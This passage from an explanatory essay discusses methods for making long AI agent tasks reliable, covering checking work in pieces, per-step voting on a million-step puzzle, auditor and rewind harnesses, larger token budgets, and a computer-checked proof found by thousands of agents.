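*The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that having a model check and correct its own answers does not reliably improve its reasoning unless it gets outside information, such as a test result. In the invoice job, the bank statement could provide that information.

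### Checking the work in pieces

Checking an agent's work partway through can take much less computing than retrying whole jobs. Consider a four-hour task and an agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing each hour's work. A full attempt succeeds one time in 16, so the agent needs 16 attempts on average, or 64 task-hours if we count each attempt as four. Suppose instead that the firm can divide the task into four one-hour pieces and check each before the next begins. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes eight task-hours.

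Repeating only the piece that failed saves both computing and checking time. If a check takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the work, checking 16 full attempts at this four-hour task takes 16 hours, four times as long as doing it by hand. Checking the pieces takes two hours in total.

These figures are for a constant hazard. If the hazard falls over time, with the shape parameter of 0.6 discussed earlier, the undivided task takes about 20 task-hours instead of 64, while the four pieces still take eight.

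Much professional work is hard to divide like this. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A new agent that takes over after two hours needs to know much of what those hours revealed.

Each piece of a task also needs its own standard of correctness. The agents that rewrote Bun could work on one file at a time because the old program showed what each file had to do. Half of a market analysis has no such standard, and its early choices may look reasonable until the conclusions turn out not to follow. Someone has to decide how to divide the work and what would make each piece acceptable, which can be a large part of the professional's job.

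### Voting on each of a million steps

When every step has one definite answer, repeated attempts can replace an outside checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

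The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

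1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy per reply, using one reply per step would almost never get through a million steps without an error. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would succeed 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed 99.9% of the time. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. It needed more than three million model calls. However, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per step.

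The formula assumes that mistakes on the same step are independent, but they weren't entirely. Some steps were unusually error-prone for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers therefore threw away long or badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

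Voting fails when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a faded scan makes the model misread an amount in the same way 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right amount only 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead gives it only 2% of the time.

The puzzle is also far simpler than office work. A short program can solve it, the prompt contained the strategy, and each position held all the information the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and left the harder problem of planning for later work. Still, many office jobs contain steps of this kind. The manufacturer could run the invoice job twice, for about $10 in total, and have software compare the amounts. If each run misreads 1% of invoices at random, the two will disagree on about 0.6 invoices a month on average. The bookkeeper could check only those amounts, but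 would miss any scans that both runs misread in the same way and would still have to review the judgments about duplicates.

### Going back to the last good point

Two systems from August 2026 try to protect agents on work that nobody has divided into steps in advance.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece with a fresh context. An auditor, which can view files and screens but can't change them, then checks what the executor did. The manager marks work complete only if the auditor confirms it. The table shows the results with Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, where the researchers work.

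| Test | Success without the system | Success with it | Tokens per task | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many | 1.5 times as many |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work), output tokens only | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer | 31% fewer |

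The WeaveBench result is better evidence than the OSWorld one because both agents on WeaveBench had the same model and tools. On OSWorld, the new system could use the command line, while the original agent worked through the screen one action at a time. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens.

The extra checking required less computing with a stronger model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the system tripled Qwen's token use but cut that of Claude Opus 4.7 by a third, and both models' scores rose. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus passed the audits in fewer rounds. Audits can also stop an agent from repeating a failed approach. In one task, the original Qwen agent returned to an unresponsive window for more than 400 steps, while the new system recorded the failure and worked on what was still missing. However, audits can't make up for a skill the model lacks, and results on some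 short analytical tasks improved little or got worse.

The other system lets an agent undo its work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, saved the agent's context and files at every model call. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. They tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements.

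| Method after a rejected attempt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen earlier point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rewinding had a statistically clear advantage over starting again for GPT-5.4, but not for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Restarting restores damaged files but discards all the good work done before the damage. In one assignment, GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library, then ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it had to preserve. An agent that started from scratch 26 times never met all the requirements. With rewinding, the agent kept the repairs, recovered the six files and finished.

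All three parts of the method mattered. When GPT-5.4 restored its context but left the damaged files in place, its success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than if it had simply carried on. Without the note about the failed attempt, the success rate was 51.2%.

Zhuang and colleagues report no token or dollar costs, so we can't tell whether these gains are worth the expense. The agents also had unusually good feedback, because after each submission an exact checking program identified the first requirement they had failed. The manufacturer's agent would need another way to detect its mistakes. Rewinding also restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

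### Larger token budgets

An agent can also spend extra computing on a single longer run, which gives it more time to think, test its work and change its approach. The running-sum experiments showed that thinking largely prevents a model from copying its own earlier errors. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what larger budgets add beyond that. They gave six models far more tokens than usual, shortened the history when it grew too long, and let the models submit as many answers as they liked.

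| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

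Results on the software tests improved little, partly because the usual limits were already high. HealthBench results barely improved with a budget more than 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

A user with no way to check the answers would gain less than the table suggests, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when it didn't.

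The largest gains are in cybersecurity, where an agent can usually test whether an attack works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a 20-fold increase in the budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on such tasks about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14. An average run with the larger budget cost only about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

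The success rate in those tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If one doubling adds five points, gaining the next five takes as many additional tokens as the whole budget so far, at least in runs that haven't yet succeeded. AISI also found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit increased, because the last tokens went mostly to runs that had already gone wrong beyond recovery. A buyer with data from enough past runs could set a spending cap near the level where the cost per success was lowest.

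Researchers disagree about whether the gains level off. AISI saw no plateau in simulated attacks on computer networks between 10 million and 100 million tokens. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the team collecting METR's results on machine-learning research tasks expected scores to stop rising with more attempts and was surprised by how long they kept improving. By contrast, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau among the models of every release period it studied. The studies used different tasks and models, so both patterns could be real. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

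### Ten thousand agents and an exact checker

Very large amounts of computing can solve hard problems in mathematics, where proofs can be checked exactly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

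The agents' combined running time was up to 880,000 hours, or about a century. If each step took half a minute and was priced as in the earlier 100-step run, that would cost about $6.6 million. The true cost could be very different, since the agents' contexts may have been much longer and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices.

A proof checker makes such a search worthwhile because it never accepts an invalid proof (f is zero), however rarely the agents succeed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. If the checker also accepted 1% of wrong proofs, it would pass about 100 wrong proofs for each right one, and mathematicians would have to read them all. A long proof also divides into smaller results that the software can check one by one, so agents can keep each confirmed result and build on it. People still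 have to make sure that the computer checked the statement they wanted to prove.

The case shows that massive computing can solve an extremely hard problem, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which result to announce and failed searches are rarely publicized. Credit for the method is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the agents' search was much narrower than the problem's fame suggests.

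Few office jobs have a checker that good, but some have one for part of the work. Software can confirm that the manufacturer's ledger adds up and that each payment appears on the bank statement, so an agent could cheaply retry those parts until they pass. But someone would have to ask the supplier whether two identical invoices are a mistake or two real orders, because even ten thousand agents could not work that out from the same thirty files.
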